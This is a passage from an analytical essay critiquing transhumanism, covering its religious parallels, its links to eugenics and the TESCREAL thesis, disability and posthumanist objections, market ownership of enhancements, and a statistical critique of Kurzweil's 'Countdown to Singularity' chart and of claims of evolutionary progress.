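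Tirosh-Samuelson (2012), in *Transhumanism as a Secularist Faith*, makes a similar distinction within the movement. She calls the strand that concentrates on enhancement in the present "straightforwardly secular", an heir to nineteenth-century naturalism and utilitarianism. She finds many religious themes in the strand that looks forward to immortality in cyberspace. The religious reading mainly concerns the future that Kurzweil and Moravec describe, though critics often use it against transhumanism as a whole.

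The religious account explains the hope of immortality better than reverse adaptation does, since people held that hope thousands of years before computers existed. Geraci also compares the United States with Japan, where Shinto attributes spiritual power to both natural and manufactured objects, and Shinto priests performed ceremonies when factories installed their first robots. Japanese writing on robotics, he argues, shows that people can think about such machines without hoping to leave the body behind. If the machines alone produced that hope, one would expect to find it wherever people built them. But perhaps the hope owes less to any particular religion than to the fear of death. The sociologist and transhumanist James Hughes, in *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-Millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, grants that transhumanism expresses ancient aspirations, which he thinks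 are common to many cultures. In his view, these aspirations had only religious and magical outlets until the Enlightenment supplied new ones.

Not every critic accepts the comparison between transhumanism and religion. A writer for The New Atlantis, a magazine often hostile to transhumanism, argues that biblical religion is fundamentally about a God who made the world, acts in it and expects people to behave in certain ways. The writer considers angelic bodies and a coming kingdom less important. Most transhumanists don't believe in such a God, so the writer finds it hard to see how transhumanism could replace biblical religion.

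Even a close resemblance would not make the claims false. Georges Lemaître, who proposed that the universe expanded from a tiny initial state, was a Catholic priest, and some physicists distrusted his theory because it sounded like Genesis, but it was right. Geraci says that the promises deserve attention because they shape public discussion and funding, "whether or not they are plausible", and he does not offer his reading as a refutation. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) applies Geraci's reading to more recent talk of a broken world and an imperfect body that technology will fix, and there too a resemblance would not make the claims false.

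The origin of a value does matter when people keep the value after giving up its original justification. Many Christians see death as a fault in the world because God made people for eternal life. Someone who no longer believes in God but still sees death as a fault needs another reason. A good one is that death deprives people of years they would have enjoyed. It is much harder to find a secular reason why the stars ought to become conscious. A believer can say that God created the universe for the sake of mind. If there is no creator, Kurzweil's claim that this is the universe's "ultimate destiny" is at most a prediction, which gives no reason to think it should happen.

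### Goods that serve almost any aim

Transhumanists can answer all these critics by pointing out that some capacities are useful whatever a person wants. Philosophers who defend enhancement, such as Allen Buchanan and Julian Savulescu, call them general-purpose means. Pneumonia, for example, interferes with the lives of both a monk and a mountaineer, though they want very different things. The argument replaces the hidden value premise with an explicit and modest one, that it is generally good for people to be able to pursue their own aims. It doesn't require ranking those aims or having an ideal of the better human. It also explains why being unable to remember names is a limitation but being unable to digest one's own brain is not.

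The argument is very strong for health, and nearly as strong for extra years in good health and for the ability to remember what we want to remember. Hauskeller objects that control over memory would destroy it, because memories tie us to a past we did not choose. He also objects that an emotion we could switch on and off would no longer be an emotion. This may be true of complete control, but people already write diaries to remember and go for walks to calm down, and they still have memories and emotions.

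The argument from general usefulness weakens as the enhancements get larger. A gardener who keeps forgetting when she planted the beans could use a better memory, but she has no obvious use for one a million times larger, and few aims would need that much storage. General usefulness is therefore a reason to have as much of a capacity as one's aims require, but not an unlimited amount.

Even useful capacities can hinder what a person wants to do. Forgetting the details of a quarrel may help a man who wants to forgive his brother. Hauskeller cites a study in which children with higher IQs at age eight were more likely to have depressive symptoms from thirteen onwards. This correlation does not prove that raising a child's intelligence would make her unhappy, but it is a reason to check before assuming that more intelligence helps with everything.

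Abilities that are useful for many purposes are also useful for bad ones. A magazine article that Hauskeller quotes imagines smart drugs helping cancer researchers race towards a cure and making Wall Street executives wiser. Hauskeller thinks the executives would more likely find better ways to enrich themselves. Sarewitz, in *Can Technology Make You Better?*, argues more broadly that better performance by individuals need not lead to progress for humanity. So even if a capacity benefits nearly everyone who has it, humanity as a whole may not benefit when most people have it.

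The most serious difficulty with the appeal to general usefulness is that it treats a person's aims as fixed. Stronger lungs would help a mountaineer climb. But a merger that supplied almost all of her thinking from outside her brain might leave her with no interest in mountains, and then it would be misleading to recommend the merger as a means to what she wants. Her new aims might be better, but someone would have to argue that they were. The appeal to general usefulness cannot provide that argument, because it was designed to avoid comparing aims.

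### Kurzweil's definition of the species

Kurzweil defines humans as the species that seeks to extend its reach. This definition assumes that every limit on what people can do is something for them to overcome, so nobody has to explain what is wrong with any particular limit. Taken literally, it implies that people should try to become able to digest their own brains, as sea squirts do, because that is beyond their physical reach. Kurzweil would no doubt reply that he means worthwhile extensions, but then he needs to say which extensions are worthwhile, and he can't get that from the definition.

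The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* distinguishes a biological use of "human", for members of *Homo sapiens*, from a moral use, for members of the moral community, and traces many apparent disagreements about enhancement to confusion between them. Kurzweil's definition of "human" is not biological, despite the word "species", because biologists do not classify animals by their ambitions. As a moral definition, it would put the rights of contented people in doubt. It is better to read it as praise for a trait that Kurzweil admires.

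Kurzweil's definition of the human is awkward even for someone who shares his admiration. In the doctoral dissertation *Transhumanism: An Ontology of the World's Most Dangerous Idea*, Ross (2019) asks whether a human will that always demands more could be fulfilled only by cancelling itself, since it ends by creating a successor that is no longer human. Kurzweil's definition lets him call the successor human, but a woman deciding whether to merge can't learn from it what she would be demanding more of, or whether she would be glad to have it.

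Kurzweil can make a better case by appealing to general usefulness than by relying on his definition. He can tell a person that repairing her heart would help her do almost anything she cares about, and that a sharper memory probably would too. To justify merging with machines, he would have to name an aim that she has now, or could come to see as worth having, and show that it requires a mind made mostly of machinery.

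## The objection that the ideal descends from eugenics and leaves people out

Historical and political critics object more to where the transhumanist ideal came from and whom it would serve than to how transhumanists argue. They often make three claims at once: that the ideal of the better human came from eugenics, the movement to improve humanity by influencing who has children; that transhumanists still rank people as eugenicists did; and that enhancement would harm or exclude people who are already badly off. Each claim needs its own evidence. Letters, memberships and citations can show where the ideal came from. To show that it is still eugenic, a critic has to find a current transhumanist argument that fails without a eugenic premise. The claim about harm and exclusion needs evidence about prices, laws and the treatment of people who refuse enhancement. For technologies that do not exist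 yet, the best evidence comes from similar existing technologies.

### Julian Huxley's eugenics

Darwin's cousin Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 from the Greek for "well born". In *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism*, Thomas (2024) counts Winston Churchill, the economist John Maynard Keynes and William Beveridge, who planned the British welfare state, among Galton's followers. The United States, Canada and Sweden all ran official eugenics programmes, and the Nazis took the idea as far as mass murder.

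Huxley supported eugenics before and after the Nazis. In a 1946 pamphlet on the aims of UNESCO, he conceded that a radical eugenic policy would be politically impossible for many years, but he wanted the organisation to inform the public so "that much that now is unthinkable may at least become thinkable". He was president of Britain's Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, according to Globaia, and in a 1962 lecture he supported voluntary insemination with sperm from outstanding donors. He opposed Nazi race theory, however, and had attacked it in *We Europeans* (1935), written with the anthropologist Alfred Haddon. His support for eugenics was not unusual among scientists of his time. *The Bare Replacement*, a historical article based partly on the papers of the American Eugenics Society, describes strong support for eugenics among geneticists and bioethicists long after 1945.

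Thomas thinks Huxley probably first used the word "transhumanism" in a 1951 article, for humanity's attempt "to overcome its limitations and to arrive at fuller fruition". Neither this definition nor the better-known essay of 1957 calls for selective breeding. But the essay compares humanity to someone who has suddenly become managing director of "the biggest business of all, the business of evolution", and says the aim should be "quality of people, not mere quantity". Huxley recommended both schools and sperm banks, and a manager of evolution could use either, so he probably saw eugenics as one means to the end he called transhumanism. His readers could still share his hopes for education while rejecting his views on breeding.

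It is less clear how much of this reached later transhumanists. Mad in America's *The Sinister Return of Eugenics in the Age of Big Tech* (2022), a reposted book review, finds "a direct line" from eugenics to transhumanism, clearest in Huxley. But Max More says he coined the modern sense of "transhumanism" independently in 1990. Transhumanists have other forerunners, such as the biologist J. B. S. Haldane. He urged scientists in the 1920s to remake life but, as Thomas notes, rejected Galton's eugenics as simplistic and immoral.

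Descent from eugenics would prove little by itself, since unemployment insurance is not eugenic just because Beveridge, who promoted it, admired Galton. The objection is stronger against transhumanists because they have kept the eugenicists' aim of raising human capacities and changed mainly the methods.

Like Bostrom, transhumanists usually reply that individuals and families would make the decisions, not the state. This separates them from the officials who sterilised people by force, but not from every eugenicist. Galton hoped his ideas would spread like a new religion, and American eugenicists ran "fitter family" contests at state fairs. The philosopher Susan Levin, whom Thomas quotes, considers Anglo-American eugenics "transhumanism's closest antecedent". Transhumanists therefore need to show that they differ from eugenicists about what makes people better, as well as about who decides.

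### The TESCREAL thesis

Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru extend the charge from transhumanists to the companies that build AI. They use the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Modern cosmists hope to spread minds through the universe. Rationalists are a community around Yudkowsky who try to reason better, effective altruists use evidence to do as much good as they can, and longtermists give great moral weight to the far future. Torres explained the acronym to a wide audience in the June 2023 Truthdig article *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, and Gebru and Torres's paper *The TESCREAL Bundle* appeared in the journal First Monday in 2024.

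Gebru and Torres want to explain why companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do almost any intellectual task. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from the research institute Gebru founded, traces the values behind much of this effort to the Anglo-American eugenics tradition. Jaiswal's *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), a detailed summary of their paper, describes how they reached this view by reading the writings of leading figures, journalists' reports on who funded whom, and histories of eugenics. They distinguish a first wave of eugenicists, who tried to change who had children, from a second wave that began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering seemed able to "improve" people within one generation. They consider the seven TESCREAL movements an example of the second wave.

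Part of their evidence concerns people and money. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others fit several of the seven categories, and a small group of current and former billionaires has given the movements tens of billions of dollars. The institutions also overlap. The founders of DeepMind, now Google's main AI laboratory, approached Peter Thiel at the Singularity Summit, an annual conference run by Yudkowsky's institute, and he became one of their first investors. This is good evidence that believers in the Singularity helped to start the race for AGI.

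The historical link between transhumanism and AGI research does not show that transhumanist beliefs still drive that research. Gebru and Torres accept that many people who work on AGI hold none of these views, but they argue that the ideologies still drive the race to build it. A company might also pursue AGI because it expects large profits, and computer scientists wanted to build thinking machines well before the Extropian movement began. Researchers could separate these explanations by looking for decisions that cost a company money and that only the ideology explains, or by comparing laboratories whose founders had contact with the movements to those whose founders had none. If the laboratories without that contact pursue AGI just as eagerly, the ideology explains less than Gebru and Torres suppose.

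Gebru and Torres's evidence about ideas mostly concerns intelligence. They trace the movements' "obsession with IQ" to the first eugenicists and point to support for Charles Murray, co-author of *The Bell Curve*, which suggested that genes may partly explain racial differences in average IQ. Bostrom, a leading transhumanist, claimed in a 1996 email to the Extropians' mailing list that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and used a racial slur. He repudiated the email in 2023. According to Globaia, Gebru and Torres also note that Bostrom's 2002 paper on threats to humanity lists "dysgenic pressures", the fear that less intelligent people are having more children. But in the same passage, Bostrom wrote that IQ scores had been rising and that new technology would make the matter irrelevant long before evolution could have much effect.

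These statements show that some prominent members held or repeated eugenic ideas, but not whether the movements depend on those ideas. Someone can think that a better memory would help almost anyone without having a theory about which groups have good memories. But a writer who measures a person's worth by a single score has kept the most harmful part of Galton's thinking, even if they never mention race.

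Gebru and Torres also find a shared story about the end of history, in which AGI brings either paradise or extinction. They think both predictions help the companies. A firm that presents AGI as a threat to humanity can call itself a safety organisation while it builds unsafe products. Describing systems as if they were people draws attention away from the firm's responsibility for workers and users. The systems also need enormous resources, and Gebru and Torres argue that the environmental damage falls mostly on marginalised groups.

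Gebru and Torres's main conclusion is that nobody can make AGI safe, because nobody can specify what it is for. Engineers can test a bridge because they know what loads it will carry, but they cannot list the uses of a machine meant to do everything. Gebru and Torres therefore recommend "well-defined, well-scoped systems". The argument applies best to a general system released to the public, since people will use it in ways that nobody tested. A hospital that wants such a system only for writing discharge letters can test it on that task. Developers can also test a general system for particular dangers, such as help with making weapons, although they may overlook others.

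The conclusion that researchers should give up AGI as their goal does not depend on Galton. If untestable machines are dangerous, they would be just as dangerous had eugenics never existed. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) also argues for giving up the goal, because researchers need more specific aims, several approaches and contributions from more communities.

### Replies to the acronym

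The first substantial reply came from transhumanists on the political left. In *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL* (2023), James Hughes and the researcher Eli Sennesh answered early statements of the thesis, before the full paper appeared. They complained that the thesis lumped together philosophies with incompatible tenets and neglected a long left-wing tradition of hope in technology. Thomas's history supports their claim about this tradition, since H. G. Wells was a socialist and contemporaries knew Haldane and the physicist J. D. Bernal as "red scientists". Hughes wants society to make enhancement available to everyone, which has little in common with selectively breeding people judged to be the best.

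Hughes and Sennesh were less fair in calling the thesis a conspiracy theory. A conspiracy theorist typically claims that people coordinate in secret, but Gebru and Torres cite public donations, published books and known friendships. Hughes and Sennesh still objected to the acronym two years later, in Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times* (2025). They also discussed an alternative to "bourgeois futurism" there.

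Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* defines the seven movements one by one, which makes their differences easier to see. A nurse who follows effective altruists' advice and gives a tenth of her salary to buy mosquito nets may have no interest in space colonies or posthumans. But the magazine calls cosmism a near-synonym of Extropianism, so at least two of the seven belong together. The acronym may be a reasonable name for a social network but a poor guide to what any one member believes. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023), a survey of the dispute between AI ethics and AI alignment researchers, describes "distinct but overlapping communities". It also reports that some critics trace all concerns about alignment to eugenics. Their claim goes too far, because a person can fear losing control of a powerful machine for the same reasons they would fear losing control of a nuclear reactor.

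### Becker and Ćirković

The science journalist Adam Becker makes a political case that does not depend on Huxley. In *More Everything Forever* (2025), he denies that Kurzweil's exponential trends will last long enough to produce a Singularity, and he treats superintelligent AI as a fantasy that flatters the billionaires who fund it. He also argues that greater intelligence would not do what its advocates promise, and this argument would keep much of its force even if superintelligence were built. Ćirković (2026), in *The penalty of Adams*, quotes him as saying that most of humanity's greatest problems are "social problems, requiring social solutions". If an army blocks a road to starve a city, for example, a more intelligent machine might plan a better food convoy, but the general would still have to let it through.

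Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, replies that Becker contradicts himself. He argues that if superintelligence is impossible, heavy regulation isn't needed to stop companies from building it. But people can do harm while attempting the impossible. Alchemists never made gold, but a town would still have had good reason to stop them from dumping mercury in the river. Becker can believe, without contradiction, that companies will never build a superintelligence and that they will waste money and electricity trying.

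Ćirković is more persuasive on the line between social and technical problems. He cites the novelist Ursula Le Guin, who called technology "the active human interface with the material world", which covers far more than computers. Contraception, for example, was a chemical invention that changed families and workplaces. Yet this broad definition does not help Kurzweil much, because if courts and trade unions are technologies too, Becker can say that the world needs better courts more than it needs brain implants.

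Ćirković also defines transhumanism very broadly, as any view on which the human condition is not fixed and people can use knowledge to improve it. By that definition, anyone who campaigns for vaccination is a transhumanist, and perhaps Becker is too. Transhumanism in this sense is easy to defend, but Becker was attacking narrower hopes, such as immortality and endless growth. Ćirković thinks that Becker focuses on California and so overlooks the movement's followers in many cultures. He adds that newer forms of life need not wipe out older ones, and that nobody will have a future without work to prevent human extinction. Becker admits that he does not know what should replace "an immortal future in space", and Ćirković treats this as an admission that Becker's position is bankrupt. But a critic can recognise that an ideal is flawed without knowing what should replace it.

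### Ranking bodies by what they can do

Critics from disability studies focus on what transhumanists now believe. Gregor Wolbring, a biochemist and thalidomide survivor at the University of Calgary, uses "ableism" for the habit of prizing certain abilities so highly that people without them seem deficient. In several papers from 2008, he described a transhumanist form of ableism that treats every human body as defective until it is upgraded. He expects people who cannot afford the upgrades to become a new class of disabled people. In *The Bioethics of Enhancement* (2016), the philosopher Melinda Hall argues that defenders of enhancement treat disability as the standard example of a life going badly, and seek to remedy it by changing the person's body instead of her surroundings.

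Suppose a woman who uses a wheelchair cannot enter her local library because it has steps. Her difficulty depends on both her legs and the steps, so either an exoskeleton or a ramp would solve it. Anyone who assumes her body is the problem will think first of the exoskeleton. The ramp would be cheaper, would also help people with prams, and would not require her to change.

Transhumanists answer that enhancement should be voluntary. Morphological freedom would protect a Deaf man who does not want an implant as much as a hearing man who wants sharper hearing. They can add that valuing a capacity is different from valuing a person by it. For example, a surgeon can replace a patient's hip without thinking she mattered less when she limped.

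This reply is sound when an adult asks for a change to her own body. Choosing between embryos is different because it decides which of several possible people will exist, so it makes nobody's life better than it would otherwise have been. Parents may want to avoid having a child with a disease that makes life short and painful without thinking less of anyone who has it. But if they choose the embryo with the highest predicted intelligence, they are ranking possible people by capacity, even though no official told them to.

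As with Heylighen's global brain, people who are free to refuse an enhancement may still be worse off if they do, and they may even come to count as disabled. Suppose an implant lets people read a contract in one minute instead of ten. While few people have it, banks give every customer an hour. Once nearly everyone has it, banks may allow only five minutes. A woman without the implant who reads as well as her mother did will then have a disability that her mother did not have, because she will have to ask for special treatment.

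Something similar happened with literacy. A medieval farm worker could manage without reading, but someone who cannot read today struggles to rent a flat. Few people conclude that reading was a mistake. Most governments teach every child to read, and well-run offices help adults who never learned. Wolbring's prediction is therefore a reason to spread useful enhancements widely and to protect people who go without them.

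### "Man" as the measure

Critical posthumanists question the ideal of "the human" itself and, despite the similar name, often oppose transhumanists. Lockhart (2025), in *Transhumanism as Capitalist Continuity*, explains that transhumanists want to strengthen the rational, independent individual whom Enlightenment thinkers admired. Critical posthumanists doubt that such an individual ever existed, and they stress how much people depend on one another, other species and their tools.

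The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles begins *How We Became Posthuman* (1999) with Moravec's proposal to copy a mind into a computer. She asks how anyone came to think that a mind could leave its body, and finds part of the answer in the mathematics of information. In 1948 the engineer Claude Shannon defined the information in a message by the message's probability, so that a message with probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits. The result of a fair coin toss carries one bit, whatever depends on it. Leaving out the meaning and the medium made sense for telephone engineers, because their equipment had to carry any message. Hayles thinks that later writers went from measuring information without regard to its medium to imagining that it needs no particular body. She fears a culture in which people treat their bodies as "fashion accessories rather than the ground of being".

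Moravec could reply that he never supposed a mind could exist without a body of some kind, since the copy would run on a machine. The dispute is then about how much of a person's thinking depends on having a human body, including its hormones, hands and stomach. The history of information theory shows why people might have overlooked the body, but neuroscience and philosophy are needed to establish whether they were wrong to. Hayles's criticism, like Geraci's religious reading, applies less to people who would keep their bodies.

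In *The Posthuman* (2013), the philosopher Rosi Braidotti starts from Leonardo da Vinci's drawing of a well-proportioned man inside a circle and a square. She argues that this "Man" served as the measure of all things although he was specifically male, white, European and able-bodied, and that women, colonised peoples and disabled people then looked like imperfect copies. If she is right, people who try to make a better human may simply produce more of the traits the old model already had, such as self-control and independence.

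Her argument is strongest when it targets a particular goal. For example, an engineer may assume that everyone wants to live without help, while a man who has needed daily care since birth might prefer kinder and better-paid carers to a device that let him live alone. But a grandmother in Lagos can hope to reach 120 without measuring herself against Leonardo's drawing. A goal can be common among rich white men and still be good for other people, so critics have to ask the people concerned.

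Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, apply a related argument to AI safety, the field that tries to prevent dangerous behaviour by AI systems. They draw on Gebru and Torres's account of the field's origins and on the philosopher Sylvia Wynter, who argues that Western thought lets a white, middle-class "Man" stand for all of humanity and defines him above all against Black people. Silva and Oduro expected safety researchers to treat harm to Black people as outside their field, and they said in advance which results would prove them wrong.

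To test this, they used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent of the yearly total. Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black or African-diaspora communities. Three ethics conferences, which published 2.5 per cent of all the papers, accounted for 55 per cent of those that focused on race.

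The definitions produced part of this result. Silva and Oduro gave each paper one main category, with discrimination under ethics and loss of control under safety, so a paper about racist software would normally count as ethics, however dangerous the software was. Only three of the 254 papers that focused on race described racial harm in the language of safety, a finding that depends less on these categories. Even so, the counts show a separation between the fields without showing that eugenics caused it, since researchers might have divided the work this way because of their training or funding.

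The separation can matter whatever caused it. Silva and Oduro report that companies' safety frameworks commonly set a level of danger from weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control that would require action, but most, with exceptions such as Nvidia and Cohere, set no such level for racial discrimination. When an interviewer asked the physicist Max Tegmark about harms such as surveillance, he said that once everyone is extinct, other issues "cease to even matter". Extinction would also make cancer irrelevant, but that is no reason to stop treating cancer. How much effort preventing extinction deserves depends on how likely extinction is and how much the effort would help. Black people have as much reason as anyone to want a catastrophe prevented, since they would die in it too, but the same company can check its products for both catastrophic risks and racial discrimination.

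### Who would own enhancement, and who would get it

Thomas's own argument is more about the economy than about the ideal's descent from eugenics. More and the designer Natasha Vita-More say that transhumanism needs inclusivity, plurality and the continuous questioning of knowledge. Thomas doubts that any of these could survive if enhancement developed under present-day capitalism. He argues that transhumanists discuss technologies without considering that companies will develop them for a market, under pressure to repay investors and beat rivals. He also thinks that an emphasis on individual choice lets transhumanists blame individuals when enhancing themselves, or refusing to, turns out badly.

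The most familiar worry is that only the rich could afford enhancement. Kurzweil answers that new technologies start out expensive and unreliable and then become cheap, as mobile phones did. This is a strong reply for many products, but a delay can have lasting effects. Suppose two families have equal savings that grow by 3 per cent a year. One buys an enhancement that raises its rate to 5 per cent, and the other buys it twenty years later, when the price has fallen. By then the first family has (1.05/1.03)²⁰, or about 1.47, times as much as the second. Both families' savings then grow at 5 per cent, so the relative gap stops widening but does not close.

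Public provision could shorten the delay, as vaccination programmes do, and Hughes and other left-leaning transhumanists favour it. But it would not fully answer Thomas's objection, because the market also influences which enhancements anyone develops. An employer might pay well for a drug that keeps warehouse staff alert through a night shift. There is less money in a drug that helps them enjoy a quiet Sunday, though the staff might prefer it.

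Ownership is also a problem, because a device in a person's brain might depend on a company's software for as long as she lives, whereas she usually owns her glasses outright. Lockhart imagines people whose enhancements slow down when they miss a payment, and a parent who must accept new terms of service or lose contact with the children. Lockhart sorts these customers into Apple, Meta and Google humans, and argues that the companies would shape what their customers want to become as well as what they can do.

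These imagined cases show only what could happen, but a real one comes close. After Second Sight, an American maker of retinal implants, ran into financial trouble around 2020, more than 350 blind people had devices in their eyes that the company no longer properly supported. People can end up in this position without any superhuman ambition if they rely on a useful implant and its supplier fails. Rules on repairs, data and long-term support might prevent much of the harm, so the case is a stronger argument against unregulated ownership than against implants.

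Other critics look at the beliefs of the people who run the companies. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of how AI executives talk, describes a belief that technical solutions are better than all others, and links it to transhumanism. *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations* finds a similar outlook in large technology companies and the US government, where it makes political disagreements seem like problems that more intelligence would remove. Such beliefs could distort decisions about enhancement even if every product were safe and affordable. For example, a city council that thinks memory implants will soon solve its schools' problems may stop hiring teachers, which would leave children worse off even if the implants arrived.

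### A case that already exists

Embryo screening is a fairer test of the eugenic charge than speculation about the Singularity because people already use it. At least one American company has offered couples a ranking of their embryos by predicted intelligence. Knowing whether its founders read Galton would not tell a couple whether to use the service. To judge whether the service is eugenic now, one would examine the assumptions behind it. A couple might think that a slightly higher score would make school a little easier for their child, or they might hold the belief that made eugenics dangerous, that a cleverer child would be a more valuable person.

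Denmark has offered screening for Down's syndrome to all pregnant women since 2004. Nearly all those who receive a diagnosis end the pregnancy, although no law requires it. To measure the effects on people with the condition, researchers could compare how well Danish schools, hospitals and employers treated them before and after 2004, and make the same comparison in countries where fewer women choose screening. If support fell as fewer people were born with the condition, free choice by parents would not have been enough to protect those already living with it. If support held steady or improved, Wolbring and Hall would have less reason to expect that choosing against a disability leads people to value disabled lives less.

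## Does evolution have a direction, and would it tell us what to value?

Kurzweil presents the merger of people and machines as the next step in a process that has been speeding up since life began. This is a claim about history, and its truth doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of the merger. The process could have the direction he describes and still lead to an outcome that people should not welcome.

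### The Countdown chart

Kurzweil's main evidence that biology and technology form one accelerating process is his "Countdown to Singularity" chart, from the opening chapter of his 2005 book. Each point is a milestone, such as the first reptiles, agriculture or the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows the milestone's age, and the vertical axis shows the years until the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so each division multiplies the number of years by ten. The points fall close to a straight line, with the interval between milestones shrinking from about two billion years, between the origin of life and complex cells, to fourteen years, between the personal computer and the World Wide Web.

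One objection is that Kurzweil picked milestones to suit his theory. He replies that the line "does not depend on my particular selection of events". When he combines fifteen lists of key events, from sources that include the Encyclopaedia Britannica, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, the points again follow a line, though a thicker one because the sources disagree about dates and about which events matter. The physicist Theodore Modis grouped the events into 28 clusters, which he called "canonical milestones", and Kurzweil finds the same progression in those.

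### How the choice of milestones produces the line

Suppose each milestone on a list is a fixed fraction *r* of the age of the one before. A milestone of age *T* is then followed by one of age *rT*, and the gap between them is *T* − *rT* = (1 − *r*)*T*. Taking logarithms gives

log(gap) = log *T* + log(1 − *r*).

On Kurzweil's axes this is a straight line with a slope of 1. The line follows from the spacing of the chosen milestones and requires no assumption about how fast anything was changing.

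If *r* is 1/3, every gap is two-thirds of the milestone's age:

| Milestone | Age in years | Years to the next |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3 billion | 2 billion |
| 2nd | 1 billion | 667 million |
| 3rd | 333 million | 222 million |
| 10th | 152,000 | 102,000 |
| 14th | 1,900 | 1,250 |
| 18th | 23 | 15 |

Eighteen milestones are enough to get from the early history of life to the recent past, and Kurzweil's chart has about twenty.

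Nobody would have to choose milestones so regularly. If *r* varied haphazardly between 0.2 and 0.8, the gaps would range from 0.8 to 0.2 of the milestone's age, a fourfold scatter that would fill only about six-tenths of one division on the chart. Few points could fall elsewhere. A gap can't be longer than the age of the milestone that begins it, so no point can lie above the diagonal. A point far below the diagonal would need two milestones close together in the remote past, say a century apart a billion years ago. Geologists can't date rocks that finely, and even if they could, no encyclopaedia would list both events.

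People naturally choose this way because they know and care more about recent events. A woman of ninety might name her marriage 60 years ago, a change of career 20 years ago, a hip operation seven years ago and a move to a smaller flat two years ago. Her list produces Kurzweil's line, although her life is not speeding up. At forty she would have produced a similar line from events that no longer seem worth mentioning.

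The biological half of the chart shows this kind of selection. Its labels include the class Mammalia, the primates, the superfamily Hominoidea, the family Hominidae, the genus *Homo* and *Homo sapiens*. Each of these groups contains humans and is a subset of the one before, so each must be younger than the last. Choosing groups that contain the domestic cat produces the same pattern. Mammals appeared roughly 200 million years ago, carnivores about 50 million, the ancestor of all living cats about 11 million, the genus *Felis* about 3 million and the domestic cat about 10,000.

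Kurzweil's line also implies that infinitely many milestones occur before the present, because each gap between milestones is a fixed share of the time remaining. In 2005 the personal computer was about 28 years old and the Web about 14, or half as old. Continuing at that ratio puts further milestones in 1998, the middle of 2001 and early 2003, with infinitely many more before the end of 2005. Ordinary exponential growth would not give a straight line on these axes, and Kurzweil himself says that growth rates will stay finite.

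He could avoid this by counting back from a future Singularity, say in 2045, instead of from the present. But adding forty years makes no visible difference to how long ago reptiles, or even the wheel, appeared, so only the last few milestones could show whether the line points to 2045 or to the year someone drew the chart.

### Modis's criticism

The fifteen lists support Kurzweil's argument less than they seem to. Combining them removes individual authors' quirks but leaves any bias they share, and nearly all of them wrote in the same few decades. The lists also aren't wholly independent, since two are Modis's own.

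Modis, whose data Kurzweil used, objected in "The Singularity Myth" (2006) that nothing in nature grows exponentially forever, and that Kurzweil had mistaken the early part of an S-curve for an exponential. The two are very hard to tell apart at first, because when an S-curve has reached 5 per cent of its final height, the exponential that matches its beginning is only about 5 per cent higher. The exponential is twice as high as the S-curve at the halfway point, and ten times as high at 90 per cent. The dates and importance of the milestones are too uncertain to show a 5 per cent difference. Modis had already fitted an S-curve to the milestones in 2002, and concluded that the rate of change was near its peak.

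Kurzweil answers this kind of criticism by saying that a new technology takes over as an old one levels off. That may be right, but Modis fitted his curve to the whole sequence of milestones, not to one technology. A more serious problem for both is that the spacing of the milestones may reflect how closely people look at different periods. If so, neither an exponential nor an S-curve fitted to that spacing measures the pace of history.

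Modis later tried a check that does not depend on the shape of the curve. In 2021 he wrote that the exponential trend implied about five new milestones in the previous twenty years, but that he could find none as important as the transistor, nuclear energy, the structure of DNA or the Internet. Many people would now add generative AI, which spread widely only after he wrote. A determined supporter of the trend could probably find the other four by including developments such as smartphones and gene editing, so the result depends on the rule for deciding what counts as a milestone.

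### Separating acceleration from attention

One test would be to draw the chart from encyclopaedias published in 1800 and 1900. If the milestones in each crowd towards its publication date, the crowding comes from the authors' attention to recent events. If the 1900 list shows the same gaps between eighteenth- and nineteenth-century milestones as a modern list does, attention is a poor explanation and the acceleration is probably real.

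Another test is to count evolutionary changes by a rule that is fixed in advance and mentions neither human beings nor the present. Kurzweil's chart includes the Cambrian explosion, more than 500 million years ago, because so many animal body plans arose then. Hardly any major ones have appeared since, so by that measure animal evolution slowed down dramatically. Counting something else, such as new kinds of nervous system, might give a different answer, but one would have to choose that measure before seeing the result.

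The data on technology are better, because economists and engineers can measure output, energy use and the cost of computing without choosing milestones. Several of these grew much faster after 1800 than before. So Kurzweil has good evidence that technical change has accelerated over the past few centuries, but very little that this continues an acceleration that began with bacteria.

### Does life become more complex?

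Biologists disagree about whether evolution makes progress. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in *Full House* (1996) that the apparent rise in complexity is mostly random spread. Life had to begin near the lower limit of complexity, since nothing much simpler than a bacterium can live independently. From there, lineages could become more complex but had almost no room to become simpler. Gould compared this to a drunk staggering at random along a pavement between a wall and a gutter. Because the wall blocks him on one side, he eventually falls into the gutter.

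Suppose a lineage starts at the minimum possible complexity and moves one unit up or down at random with each step, but can never go below that minimum. After *n* steps, its average complexity is about √(2*n*/π) units above the minimum, which is 8 units after 100 steps and 80 after 10,000. The average keeps rising although nothing favours complexity. Gould added that bacteria are still the most common organisms, and that many parasites have become simpler than their ancestors.

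Lineages already well above the limit provide a test of Gould's account. If they become simpler about as often as they become more complex, random spread is enough to explain the pattern. In the 1990s, the biologist Daniel McShea examined the backbones of mammals and found no general tendency towards complexity. That supports Gould, though backbones are only one part of one group of animals.

Richard Dawkins defended the idea of evolutionary progress in "Human Chauvinism" (1997), a review of Gould's book. He objected that Gould's definition of progress put human beings at the top, and proposed instead that a lineage progresses when it accumulates features that fit it better to its way of life. Eyes improved in this sense over many small steps. So did the legs of predators and prey, as each side's gains put pressure on the other. Dawkins and Gould can both be right, because particular lineages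 can show a trend over millions of years even if life as a whole shows none.

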